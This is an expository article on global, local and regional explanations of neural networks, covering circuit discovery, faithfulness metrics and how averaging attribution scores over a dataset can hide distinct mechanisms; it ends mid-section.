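# Global and local explanations of neural networks: finding mechanisms that averages over a whole dataset hide

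## Global, local and regional explanations

An explanation of a neural network describes how the network gets from its inputs to its outputs, simply enough for a person to follow. People need such explanations because nobody writes the network's rules. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, and people can learn little by reading those numbers. A global explanation describes how the network behaves over its whole intended range of inputs. A regional explanation covers one group of inputs, such as a class or a cluster, and a local explanation covers one input or the area very close to it. The choice matters because a network can handle different groups of inputs in different ways, and an average over all the groups may then not describe any of them accurately.

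### Activations and attribution scores

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes how a neuron combines the numbers from the layer before in a simple way, such as a weighted sum, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and use ReLU, a common nonlinear function that keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. If the layer before supplies 3 and 1, the activation is 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. If it supplies 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input.

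An attribution score estimates how much one part of the network or of the input contributed to an output. Montavon and colleagues score every pixel of a photograph that a network classified as "boat" and show the high-scoring pixels in red. They discuss several ways to compute the score. One squares the derivative of the output with respect to an input feature (such as a pixel or a column of a table), which measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that feature. Another multiplies the derivative by the feature's value. For the neuron above, at the input (3, 1), the second method gives 6 and −1, which add up to the output of 5. At (1, 4) both scores are 0, because small changes to that input don't change the output. The weights are the same in both cases, so a score can be interpreted only together with the input that produced it.

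### Circuits and ablation

Scores for parts inside the network can be used to find circuits. Researchers usually represent the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are connections through which one component influences another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges said to carry out some behaviour.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an unusually complete example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, which made circuits roughly sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar skill. One task was to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer contains a "quote detector", whose activation is positive on either kind of opening mark, and a "quote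 type classifier", whose activation is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head (a unit that moves information from one position in the text to another) uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the string. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Gao and colleagues tested whether these few parts perform the tasks by using ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes. They froze every node outside their circuits at its mean activation over the training text, and the models still performed the tasks, which shows that the circuits are sufficient. When they ablated only the circuits' own nodes, performance collapsed, so the models also need the circuits for these tasks.

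Instead of the mean, some researchers use zero as the replacement value, and others use the component's activation on a counterfactual input, typically the same prompt with one deciding detail changed. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual inputs throughout *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They cite the argument that a component then only takes values it would really have. They add that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, replacing a name in a prompt with a random name tests something different from swapping two names already there.

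### One function, different sets of inputs

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give global and local explanation a common definition. Call the network's function f and pick a set of inputs A. Let T be a candidate explanation, for instance a short list of rules that also turns inputs into outputs. Write L(T, f, A) for the error T makes when it imitates f on A, and Ω(T) for the complexity of T, for instance its number of rules. Then T explains f on A if

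L(T, f, A) ≤ (lowest error of any candidate on A) + ε, and Ω(T) ≤ κ,

where ε is a small tolerance and κ is a ceiling on complexity. For a global explanation, A is the part of the input space on which people mean to use the network. For a local one, A is a ball around a single input x*: every input within some distance r of it.

The first condition compares T only with the other candidates, not with a fixed standard, so if they all imitate f badly on A, the least bad one still passes. A global explanation can therefore satisfy the definition and still be wrong about many of the inputs.

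A need not be a ball or the whole range. If A is a class or a cluster, the explanation is regional. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) defines a regional explanation as the same explanation method with every distribution it averages over restricted to the region. Its toy model contains the term 3·X₁·X₂, where X₂ is 1 or −1 with equal chance. The effect of X₁ alone is zero when averaged over all inputs, but it is 3x₁ in the region where X₂ = 1 and −3x₁ in the region where X₂ = −1.

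Smaller sets are easier to explain. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states, as a lemma, that at equal complexity the average error of local explanations is never larger than the error of the global explanation.

On average, the best local explanations do at least as well as the global explanation, because the global explanation is also a candidate in every neighbourhood. But they leave the reader with many explanations instead of one.

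A method can also be called local but still use distant inputs. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) show this in *Regional Explanations* for local Shapley values, a popular way to divide one prediction among the input features by averaging each feature's contribution over all subsets of the others. In their example, a model computes a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ when X₆ is at most zero and a₃X₃ + a₄X₄ when X₆ is positive. When X₆ is negative, the model ignores X₃, yet X₃ generally gets a nonzero score. This happens because the calculation fills in X₆ with values from the rest of the data, and some of those values are positive, which makes the model use its second formula.

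### Where the regional category came from

Early work on images ran into the problem that regional explanations address. One way to interpret a class is to search for a prototype, an input that maximises the network's probability for that class. Montavon and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that this probability may have several separate peaks, in which case no single prototype fully represents the class. They drew on *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), which studied a neuron for the class "grocery store" that responds both to rows of produce and to a shop front seen from the car park. Earlier techniques tended to blend such forms into one image with an inappropriate mix of colours and object parts. Nguyen and colleagues sorted each class's training images into ten clusters and built a separate image for each cluster, which produced far more coherent images.

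Britton (2019) proposed regional explanations as a separate category in *VINE*, a tool for visualising models of tabular data. The running example is a model that predicts daily ridership for a bicycle-sharing scheme. A global explanation might be that warm weather increases ridership, and a local one that ridership on a given day would have been 10% higher without rain. A regional explanation might be that temperature increases ridership at weekends but matters less on weekdays. Britton treats such findings as exceptions to the global explanation. He also criticises purely local methods, arguing that nobody can debug a model by reading explanations of ten random records out of 100,000.

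Britton counts an explanation as regional if it meets at least one of two criteria. The first is that an algorithm finds a region where many points share a behaviour and describes the region succinctly. The second is that the explanation describes the shared behaviour itself. Tools that let users pick the subset by hand meet only the second. Britton reasonably objects that users may pick a subset that interests them but that the model doesn't treat differently.

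Researchers do not yet use these terms consistently. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, use "regional" much as Britton does, and list rules and the leaves of decision trees as common forms. *ReasonX* (2026) uses "group explanations" for explanations of sub-populations, which are also called cohorts or profiles. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less Is More*, use "global" for explanations of a single class, which are regional in the sense used here, and use "glocal" for methods that combine class-level and single-image explanations. When reading an unfamiliar paper, it is safer to check which inputs an explanation covers than to rely on its label.

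### The pooled workflow

Most circuit research works with a pooled analysis, one that combines measurements from all inputs before drawing conclusions. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write out the standard procedure. A researcher picks a task and collects inputs x₁ to xₙ that represent it. For each edge e and each input xᵢ, a method computes an attribution score s(e; xᵢ). The researcher then averages:

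S(e) = [s(e; x₁) + s(e; x₂) + … + s(e; xₙ)] / n

and ranks the edges by S(e). The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves enough of the behaviour on fresh inputs, usually at least 80%.

Methods differ mainly in how they compute s. Activation patching replaces one component's activation and measures the change in the output, which is exact but takes a separate run of the network for every component. Attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate the same change with a small fraction of the computation. The parts can also be single neurons instead of edges. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, scored neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, where "The parents" takes "are" and the counterfactual "The parent" takes "is". They averaged scores over 300 such pairs for each sentence type,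 kept the highest-scoring neurons, and found that about 200 recovered the behaviour almost completely.

### Faithfulness

The figure of 80% refers to faithfulness, which measures how much of the full network's behaviour a circuit recovers when everything else is ablated:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here G is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. m is usually the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the counterfactual one. Suppose that on "The parents" the full network favours "are" over "is" by 3 points, so m(G) = 3. With everything ablated it favours "is" by 2, so m(∅) = −2. If the circuit alone favours "are" by 2, its faithfulness is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network on m, and 0 means that it does no better than the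 ablated network. Faithfulness can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. A circuit that favoured "are" by 4 would score 1.2, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference.

Papers also differ in whether they average before or after dividing. Arora and colleagues average the numerator and denominator over the dataset and then divide, whereas *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) computes a ratio for each prompt and averages the ratios. These methods can give different results. If the full network scores 8 points higher than the ablated one on one prompt and the circuit recovers all 8, but on a second prompt the gap is 2 points and the circuit recovers none of it, the first method gives (8 + 0)/(8 + 2) = 0.8 and the second gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

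High faithfulness does not establish that the network depends on the circuit, since other components may take over when the circuit is removed. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) examine a well-known case in the small language model GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", certain attention heads supply "Mary", and backup heads step in if these primary heads are ablated. A standard ablation score was 0.74 for the backups and only 0.14 for the primary heads. When the researchers held downstream components at their original values to stop them compensating, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups. This distortion comes from scoring components without accounting for their interactions. It can occur on a single prompt, so choosing better inputs would not remove it.

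### Over which inputs may one average?

A circuit fits the definition by Fossemò and colleagues fairly well. The circuit is T, its number of edges is the complexity, its shortfall in faithfulness is the error, and the dataset is A. But in the pooled workflow, people choose A based on their idea of what counts as one task. Rai and colleagues object that averaging the scores treats every example as an instance of the same computation, and that the procedure never tests whether it is.

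Amoukou and Brunel offer a formal answer for input features. They measure a feature's importance on one example by how much the prediction worsens when a model has to predict without that feature. They then look for regions where the variance of every feature's importance is close to zero. Within such a region, one can safely use the average importances to explain each example.

The same test can be applied to circuits by replacing feature importance with s(e; x), but it is less conclusive there. An edge might score 0.2 on short prompts and 0.4 on long ones while performing the same function in both. An edge that scores 0.3 on every prompt might still take part in two different computations.

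## Why a network can compute differently for different inputs

A trained network applies the same weights to every input. It can still perform different computations on different inputs, because its nonlinear functions determine, for each input, which weights have an effect.

### ReLU units as switches

Take a layer of ReLU units with one weight matrix before it, W₁, and one after it, W₂. A unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, record this in a firing pattern r(x), a list with a 1 for each unit that is on at input x and a 0 for each unit that is off. Applying ReLU is the same as multiplying each sum by its entry in r(x). Leaving aside constant terms, the output is therefore W₂ diag(r(x)) W₁x, where diag(r(x)) is the matrix with r(x) on its diagonal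 and zeros elsewhere. The Jacobian, the table of derivatives saying how each output changes with each input feature, is

J(x) = W₂ diag(r(x)) W₁.

Only r(x) changes with the input, and each zero in it removes one unit's incoming and outgoing weights from the product.

A network with two input features and two units is enough to show what follows from this:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

It has only one output, so its Jacobian is a single row, the gradient.

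| Input (x₁, x₂) | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula in this region | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3, on | 1, on | y = 2x₂ | (0, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 3, on | −1, off | y = x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) |
| (1, −2) | −1, off | 3, on | y = −x₁ + x₂ | (−1, 1) |
| (−2, 1) | −1, off | −3, off | y = 0 | (0, 0) |

Each firing pattern holds over a whole region of inputs. Within a region the network is linear, so x₁ has the same effect on y whatever the value of x₂. The two features interact only across regions. For example, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to y when x₂ = 2 but subtracts 1 when x₂ = −2. Derivatives taken at a single input inside a region cannot detect this interaction.

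A layer with h units has up to 2^h firing patterns, which is over a million for 20 units. Not every pattern is a separate mechanism, since neighbouring regions may differ in one unit out of thousands and have nearly the same Jacobian. Bushnaq and colleagues call two units synchronised if they are on for exactly the same inputs in a dataset. If all the units in a layer are synchronised, W₂ and W₁ act as one combined matrix that is either on or off. The number of groups that switch independently is therefore a better guide than the number of units to how varied the layer's computation is.

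Many language models use activation functions smoother than ReLU, so their units have no sharp boundary between on and off. The models' Jacobians still change with the input, but gradually instead of in jumps, so a table of interactions computed for one class can differ from the table for another.

### Attention patterns

If xⱼ is the vector of activations at position j in the text, an attention head's output is

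a₁(x)·Vx₁ + a₂(x)·Vx₂ + … + aₙ(x)·Vxₙ.

The fixed matrix V determines what the head copies, and the attention weights aⱼ(x) determine where it copies from. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the head computes them from the input by comparing the current position with each earlier one. Suppose two positions supply the values 10 and −10. If the comparison gives them scores of 3 and 0, the standard formula turns these into weights of about 0.95 and 0.05, and the output is about 9. With the same V, scores of 0 and 3 give an output of about −9.

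Bushnaq and colleagues note that attention patterns play the same role as ReLU firing patterns. A head is linear when its attention pattern is held fixed. But a small change to an input usually leaves a ReLU pattern unchanged, while it shifts the attention weights slightly. The Jacobian of a head's output therefore has two parts, one for the change in what the head copies and one for the change in where it copies from. An analysis that freezes the attention pattern captures only the first part.

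### Weights that matter on some inputs only

When a unit is off for a given input, small changes to its weights do not affect the output for that input. A weight can therefore be essential for one group of inputs and make no difference for another.

The small network above has six weights, four going into the units and two coming out. Over a dataset with several varied inputs in every region, only four independent quantities affect the output, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it changes nothing. On inputs like (1, 2), where only the x₁ + x₂ unit is on, the other unit's three weights have no effect, which leaves two quantities. On inputs where both units are off, changing the six weights has no effect unless the changes are large enough to switch a unit on.

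The learning coefficient, a measure from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, generalises this count. Consider all the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss (the error that training minimises) is higher by less than some tolerance t, and let V(t) be the volume they fill. The learning coefficient is

λ = log₂[V(t) / V(t/2)], as t shrinks towards zero.

If many settings work equally well, the volume shrinks slowly and λ is small. In the simplest case, where the loss rises quadratically in d directions and stays flat in the others, λ = d/2. If the loss is the average squared change in the output, the small network has λ = 2 over all regions, λ = 1 on inputs like (1, 2), and λ = 0 on inputs where both units are off.

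*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) makes this measure specific to a group of inputs. Its data-refined coefficient uses the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code, instead of the training data. The researchers can also let only one head's weights vary, to estimate how much the exact values of those weights matter on the chosen data. Nobody can calculate the volume for a real transformer (the standard architecture of language models), so the researchers sample weight settings near the trained ones and measure how far the loss rises on average.

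Wang and colleagues applied this to a small transformer with two layers of attention heads, trained on a broad collection of text. Two of its heads were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or part of a word) and predict the token that followed it. The two had nearly identical coefficients on the general training data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. An ablation supported this, since the predictions that worsened most without that head tended to involve punctuation and other syntax. They acknowledge that their estimates assume the weights sit at a minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify, and that the absolute values may be inaccurate. They are more confident in the ranking of heads, which is all that the comparison between the two induction heads requires.

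Later work applies a related measure to single tokens. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) computes a "susceptibility" for each token and each of the 16 heads in a model with 3 million parameters. This value reflects whether the head helps or hinders the prediction of that token. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) discusses averaging these values over tokens that follow a recognisable pattern, such as tokens that start a word. The average is informative only if the pattern matches a real component of the data's statistical structure. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) start from the same idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, where they argue that the parameters storing "The sky is blue" should be removable on every input that doesn't use that fact.

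### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

A network can therefore compute differently on different inputs, but we need experiments to find out whether large language models do so within what people regard as one task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, including Llama3-8B. For each of the four basic operations, they used activation patching on 100 correctly answered prompts to find a circuit. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where feed-forward layers (blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers) produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96.

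Within the later feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt and found that most neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of a single number, such as being even. An automated procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to such a rule. The researchers defined the types of rule themselves, so the network's own divisions may be different.

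They then ablated all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. On prompts that fit the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on prompts that did not fit it. The neurons therefore matter more on some inputs than on others. Most answers stayed correct, partly because each prompt fits several rules and the remaining ones still favour the right answer. Ablating neurons from all the rules a prompt fits reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from rules the prompt doesn't fit.

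### Three ways to retrieve a name

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how models keep track of which things belong together. Given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", a model might find the answer in three ways:

- A positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the drink or food from the fourth pair.
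- A lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains "Tim".
- A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which the model has formed earlier.

Models need the pointer for questions like "Who loves tea?", even though it sounds redundant. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the model cannot store "tea" with "Tim" at the "Tim" token, because "tea" comes later.

To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They then copied the activations at the last token of this prompt into the run on the original prompt. If the copied activations carry a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second pair of the original prompt. If they carry the name "Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they carry a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie".

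With 20 groups of items in the prompt, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour, and the other mechanisms contributed more. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a simple formula that adds one term per mechanism, with strengths that depend on position, and fitted it to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows how similar the formula's predictions are to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. Each group has three items, and the columns show which item the question asks for.

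| Formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The lexical term is almost unnecessary when the question asks for the first item, as is the reflexive term when it asks for the last. Earlier studies had mostly used short lists, and some had asked only about the last item, which helps to explain why the positional mechanism had seemed to be a complete explanation. The formula itself averages over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, so it would hide any differences among prompts with the same positions.

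### Sound and faulty mechanisms for closing brackets

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on closing the right number of parentheses in a line of code, a task that models often get wrong. The prompts needed one, two, three or four closing parentheses, and the models treat each of these sequences as a different single token. Every model was perfect on one and two, but all the GPT-2 models scored 0% on four.

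The researchers converted the output of each attention head and neuron into scores for the four possible tokens and checked how often the correct token scored highest. They set 70% as the threshold for high accuracy. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, a model trained for programming, 27 reached it on one of the four subtasks, six on two subtasks and one on all four. That head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%.

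Most components were thus reliable only on a narrow range of inputs but kept contributing outside it. Many raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one, and the model's answer depended on the sum of all contributions. To test whether unreliable components were outweighing reliable ones, Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%, so the model already had components that could produce the right answer. The researchers caution that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the gain and that their method assumes contributions simply add up.

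### Alternative and additive mechanisms

These studies combine two situations that call for different remedies. Mechanisms can be alternatives, where different inputs use different ones, or additive, where several contribute to the output on every input. The small ReLU network contains both. The inputs (1, 2) and (1, −2) use different units, so putting these inputs in different groups separates the units. The input (2, 1) uses both units, so grouping inputs cannot separate them there.

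In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) formalize the idea that a network can compute differently for different inputs. They divide the inputs into cells and assign each cell its own causal model, a simple description of the steps the network takes to reach its output. Each model must reach a minimum faithfulness on its cell, and inputs that no model explains well enough go into a cell with a trivial model. The share of inputs outside that trivial cell measures how much the combined model explains.

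*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) sets three conditions for the additive case. Several components must each independently raise the score of the correct answer, their effects on the other possible answers must differ, and their sum must favour the correct answer even if some of them would not do so alone. The paper's toy example is a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the network answers "true" if the total exceeds 1.5. Every multiple of 6 uses both circuits, so a researcher who studied only those numbers, or only the number 12, would still find both circuits active.

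Chughtai and colleagues found this arrangement in how the language model Pythia-2.8b recalls facts. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads raise the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject, so Italy's score is raised by both groups. Some of the heads that respond to the subject do so even when their contribution is irrelevant to the question. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

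Chughtai and colleagues divided each attention head's contribution to the network's output according to the part of the prompt it came from. They found that some heads combine two separate contributions, one from the subject and one from the relation. Splitting the inputs into groups doesn't separate these contributions, because both occur on the same prompt.

The other studies fall between the two cases. In entity retrieval, sorting prompts by position would largely isolate the positional mechanism at the ends of the list, but the middle groups would still contain a mixture of mechanisms. The mechanisms in this task are also not purely additive, because they strengthen or weaken one another when they point to nearby positions. In arithmetic, "226 − 68" fits both the rule for an even first number and the rule for results between 150 and 180, so a partition that puts each prompt in only one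 group cannot separate these rules. The parentheses study is closer to the additive case, because unreliable components keep affecting the answer on inputs they handle badly.

In their 2026 paper on data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues cite all four studies as evidence that a model may process different examples of one task by different mechanisms. The entity-retrieval study supports this well, and the arithmetic study supports it in part. The parentheses study supports a weaker claim, that components differ in which inputs they handle reliably. The factual-recall study mainly shows several mechanisms working on the same prompt, so a researcher who clustered the prompts could find every mechanism in every cluster.

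## How averaging over a dataset hides differences

When groups of inputs use different mechanisms, averaging over the whole dataset can hide the difference in four ways. Scores with opposite signs can cancel. A mechanism that matters on only a few inputs can be diluted, leaving its average score too low to notice. Directions that matter for two different classes can blend into a direction that matters for neither. And a circuit can combine two mechanisms but look like one.

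### Cancellation

Suppose an edge scores +0.4 on half of the inputs and −0.4 on the other half. Its average is 0, the same as for an edge that does nothing, so the pooled workflow leaves it out of the circuit. Similarly, in the small ReLU network from the previous section, a small increase in x₁ raises y at (1, 2) and lowers it by the same amount at (1, −2), so the average derivative over these two inputs is 0.

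A faithfulness test may not reveal that a circuit is missing an edge. Suppose the full network scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one on every prompt, and the fully ablated network scores the two equally. Removing the edge changes the difference to 2.6 on half of the prompts and 3.4 on the rest. The average is still 3, so faithfulness is 1, even though the output has changed on every prompt.

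The usual remedy is to remove the signs before averaging. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) does this for attribution patching by averaging absolute values. A common alternative is the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared score. Both give 0.4 for the edge above.

Neither shows that the edge has opposite effects on two groups, because an edge that scores +0.4 on every input also gets 0.4. The signed average and the RMS together do show it, since

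RMS² = (signed average)² + variance.

The variance is 0 for the constant edge and 0.16 for the divided edge. One drawback of removing signs is that noisy edges can move up the ranking. If an edge's scores are only noise around zero, the signed average approaches 0 as the dataset grows, but the RMS does not.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a kind of cancellation that arises on a single prompt, so splitting the dataset would not prevent it. A component can influence the output directly and indirectly, through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Attribution patching only approximates these effects, and if it overstates the indirect one by 11%, the estimated total falls to 0.001. To address this, they repeat the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the derivatives that pass through that layer, and average the absolute values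 of the results.

### Dilution

Even when scores are never negative, averaging can rank an edge with a large but rare effect below one with a small but common effect. Suppose a rare edge scores 1.0 on 5% of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, while a common edge scores 0.10 on the other 95% and 0 on that 5%. The rare edge averages 0.05 and the common edge 0.095, so the rare edge ranks lower, although its effect when active is ten times as large.

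The RMS reverses the order, with 0.22 for the rare edge and 0.097 for the common one. Both averages belong to a family called power means:

Mρ = [(|s₁|^ρ + |s₂|^ρ + … + |sₙ|^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ).

An exponent ρ of 1 gives the average absolute score and 2 gives the RMS. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses power means to pool the scores of internal features over several phrasings of one fact. It reports the result for ρ = ½ as "breadth", which rewards features that recur across phrasings, and the result for ρ = 2 as "peak", which rewards features that respond strongly to any one phrasing. For the two edges, the choice of exponent decides the ranking:

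| Way of averaging | Rare edge | Common edge |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = ½ | 0.0025 | 0.090 |
| ρ = 1 (average) | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| ρ = 2 (RMS) | 0.22 | 0.097 |
| Largest single score | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A low exponent is better for finding the parts that most inputs share, and a high one for finding rare mechanisms. But a high exponent reduces dilution without eliminating it. With the plain average, the rare edge ranks above the common edge only if it matters on more than about 9% of the inputs. The RMS lowers that threshold to about 1%, but below it the rare edge still ranks lower.

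*Circuit-Diff* also discards any feature whose scores are positive for some phrasings and negative for others. This is a sensible way to remove noise when every prompt expresses the same fact, but on a dataset with several groups of inputs, it would remove features that affect the groups in opposite ways.

A faithfulness test can also miss dilution. If the gap between the full and the ablated network is the same on every prompt, a circuit that recovers the whole gap on 95% of the prompts and none of it on the other 5% has a faithfulness of 0.95, well above the usual target of 0.8. Rai and colleagues warn that pooled scores may only partly recover mechanisms that few examples use.

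### Pooling over token positions

Cancellation and dilution can both happen within a single prompt. A language model computes activations at every token, so an edge has a separate score at every position. Automatic methods commonly add these scores into one score per edge before they average over prompts. An edge that scores +0.5 at one name and −0.5 at another then gets a total of 0. An edge that scores 0.5 at a single position ranks below one that scores 0.06 at each of ten positions, because the latter's scores add up to 0.6.

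Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems in GPT-2 small, using the task described earlier in which the model has to supply the name "Mary". To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges once using absolute scores at every position and once using signed scores first added up over positions. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Rankings made by one method from different subsets of the data disagreed on only 3.9%, so chance explains little of the difference. To measure how much many small scores outweigh one large score, they compared rankings based on the sum of absolute scores and on the largest absolute score at any position. These rankings disagreed on 17.5%, against 3.6% by chance.

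Later studies suggest that the loss can be smaller. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined five Pythia language models on text with a repeated passage and found that adding signed scores over positions preserved 87–93% of their total absolute size. Between 64% and 74% of that total was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which leaves less elsewhere to cancel it. These results are compatible with those of Haklay and colleagues, because a 10% overall loss could fall mainly on a few edges and change their ranks considerably.

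*DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, sums each feature's scores across positions only after it has built the graph. The summing reduces the number of nodes about twelvefold for image targets and sixfold for text targets. Summing earlier would be riskier, because the search would miss any feature whose scores cancelled. The paper reports that cancellation did not seem to be the main limitation in the cases it analysed.

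Haklay and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each edge its own score at each position. This requires scoring the edges that carry information from one position to another through attention heads. To score one of these edges, they replace one of the vectors the head uses at a single position with its counterfactual value and recompute the head's output. They then use derivatives to estimate how much this change in output affects the answer.

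Researchers can average the scores position by position when all prompts follow one template. In other datasets, the fifth token may be a verb in one prompt and part of a name in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, using what they call a schema. For example, the subject span is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and may be "Black Plague" in another prompt. They add up the scores within each span and average each span's total over the prompts.

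On three tasks, the resulting circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position. Part of this gain is expected, because a circuit that ignores position must include each of its edges at every position, even where the edge isn't needed.

The choice of spans also mattered. In one task, GPT-2 had to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. A language model that wrote the schema from the prompts alone put all four digits of the first year into one span. At small sizes, the resulting circuits were less faithful than those from a human-designed schema, which separated the first two digits from the last two. When the researchers also told the language model which tokens influenced GPT-2 most, it made the same split, and the circuits became about as faithful as those from the human schema. The single span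 had pooled digits with different roles, since the last two digits set the limit that the answer has to exceed.

Schemas require every prompt to contain the same spans in the same order. Even with schemas, Haklay and colleagues average signed scores over prompts, so positive scores from one group of prompts can cancel negative scores from another at a given position.

### Blending

Averaging over a dataset can distort the scores of network parts that researchers chose beforehand. It can also affect which parts they find, because researchers often search for them using pooled data. An internal feature can be a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of units, and pooling can produce directions that the network doesn't use for any group of inputs.

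Take a layer with two units and suppose that, for every input in class A, the gradient of the output with respect to the two activations is (1, 0). Only the first unit matters for this class. For every input in class B, the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). A standard way to summarise a set of gradients g is to average the matrices ggᵀ and find the eigenvectors of the result. These are perpendicular directions, ranked by how large the squared gradient along them is on average. With equally many inputs in each class, the average matrix is

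M = ½ · [1, 0; 0, 0] + ½ · [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] = [0.68, 0.24; 0.24, 0.32],

where semicolons separate the rows. The top direction is (0.89, 0.45), with an eigenvalue of 0.8, and the other is (0.45, −0.89), with an eigenvalue of 0.2. The top direction lies exactly halfway between the gradients of the two classes and belongs to neither.

| | Along the top pooled direction | Along the other pooled direction |
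|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Class B | 0.89 | −0.45 |

One direction is enough to describe each class on its own, but the pooled description uses two for each class. If a researcher keeps only the top direction, 80% of the average squared gradient remains, but the two classes now look identical.

Pooling blends the classes' directions when they overlap, as they do here. If the gradient for class B were instead (0, 1) and the classes differed in size, the eigenvectors would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each class would keep its own direction. Three classes with different directions would make the problem worse, because a layer with two units has only two independent directions.

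### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, developed a method that pools gradients in this way throughout a network. They wanted to replace the units of each layer with a new set of directions, called a basis, so that each feature would influence only a few features in the next layer. The procedure has four steps:

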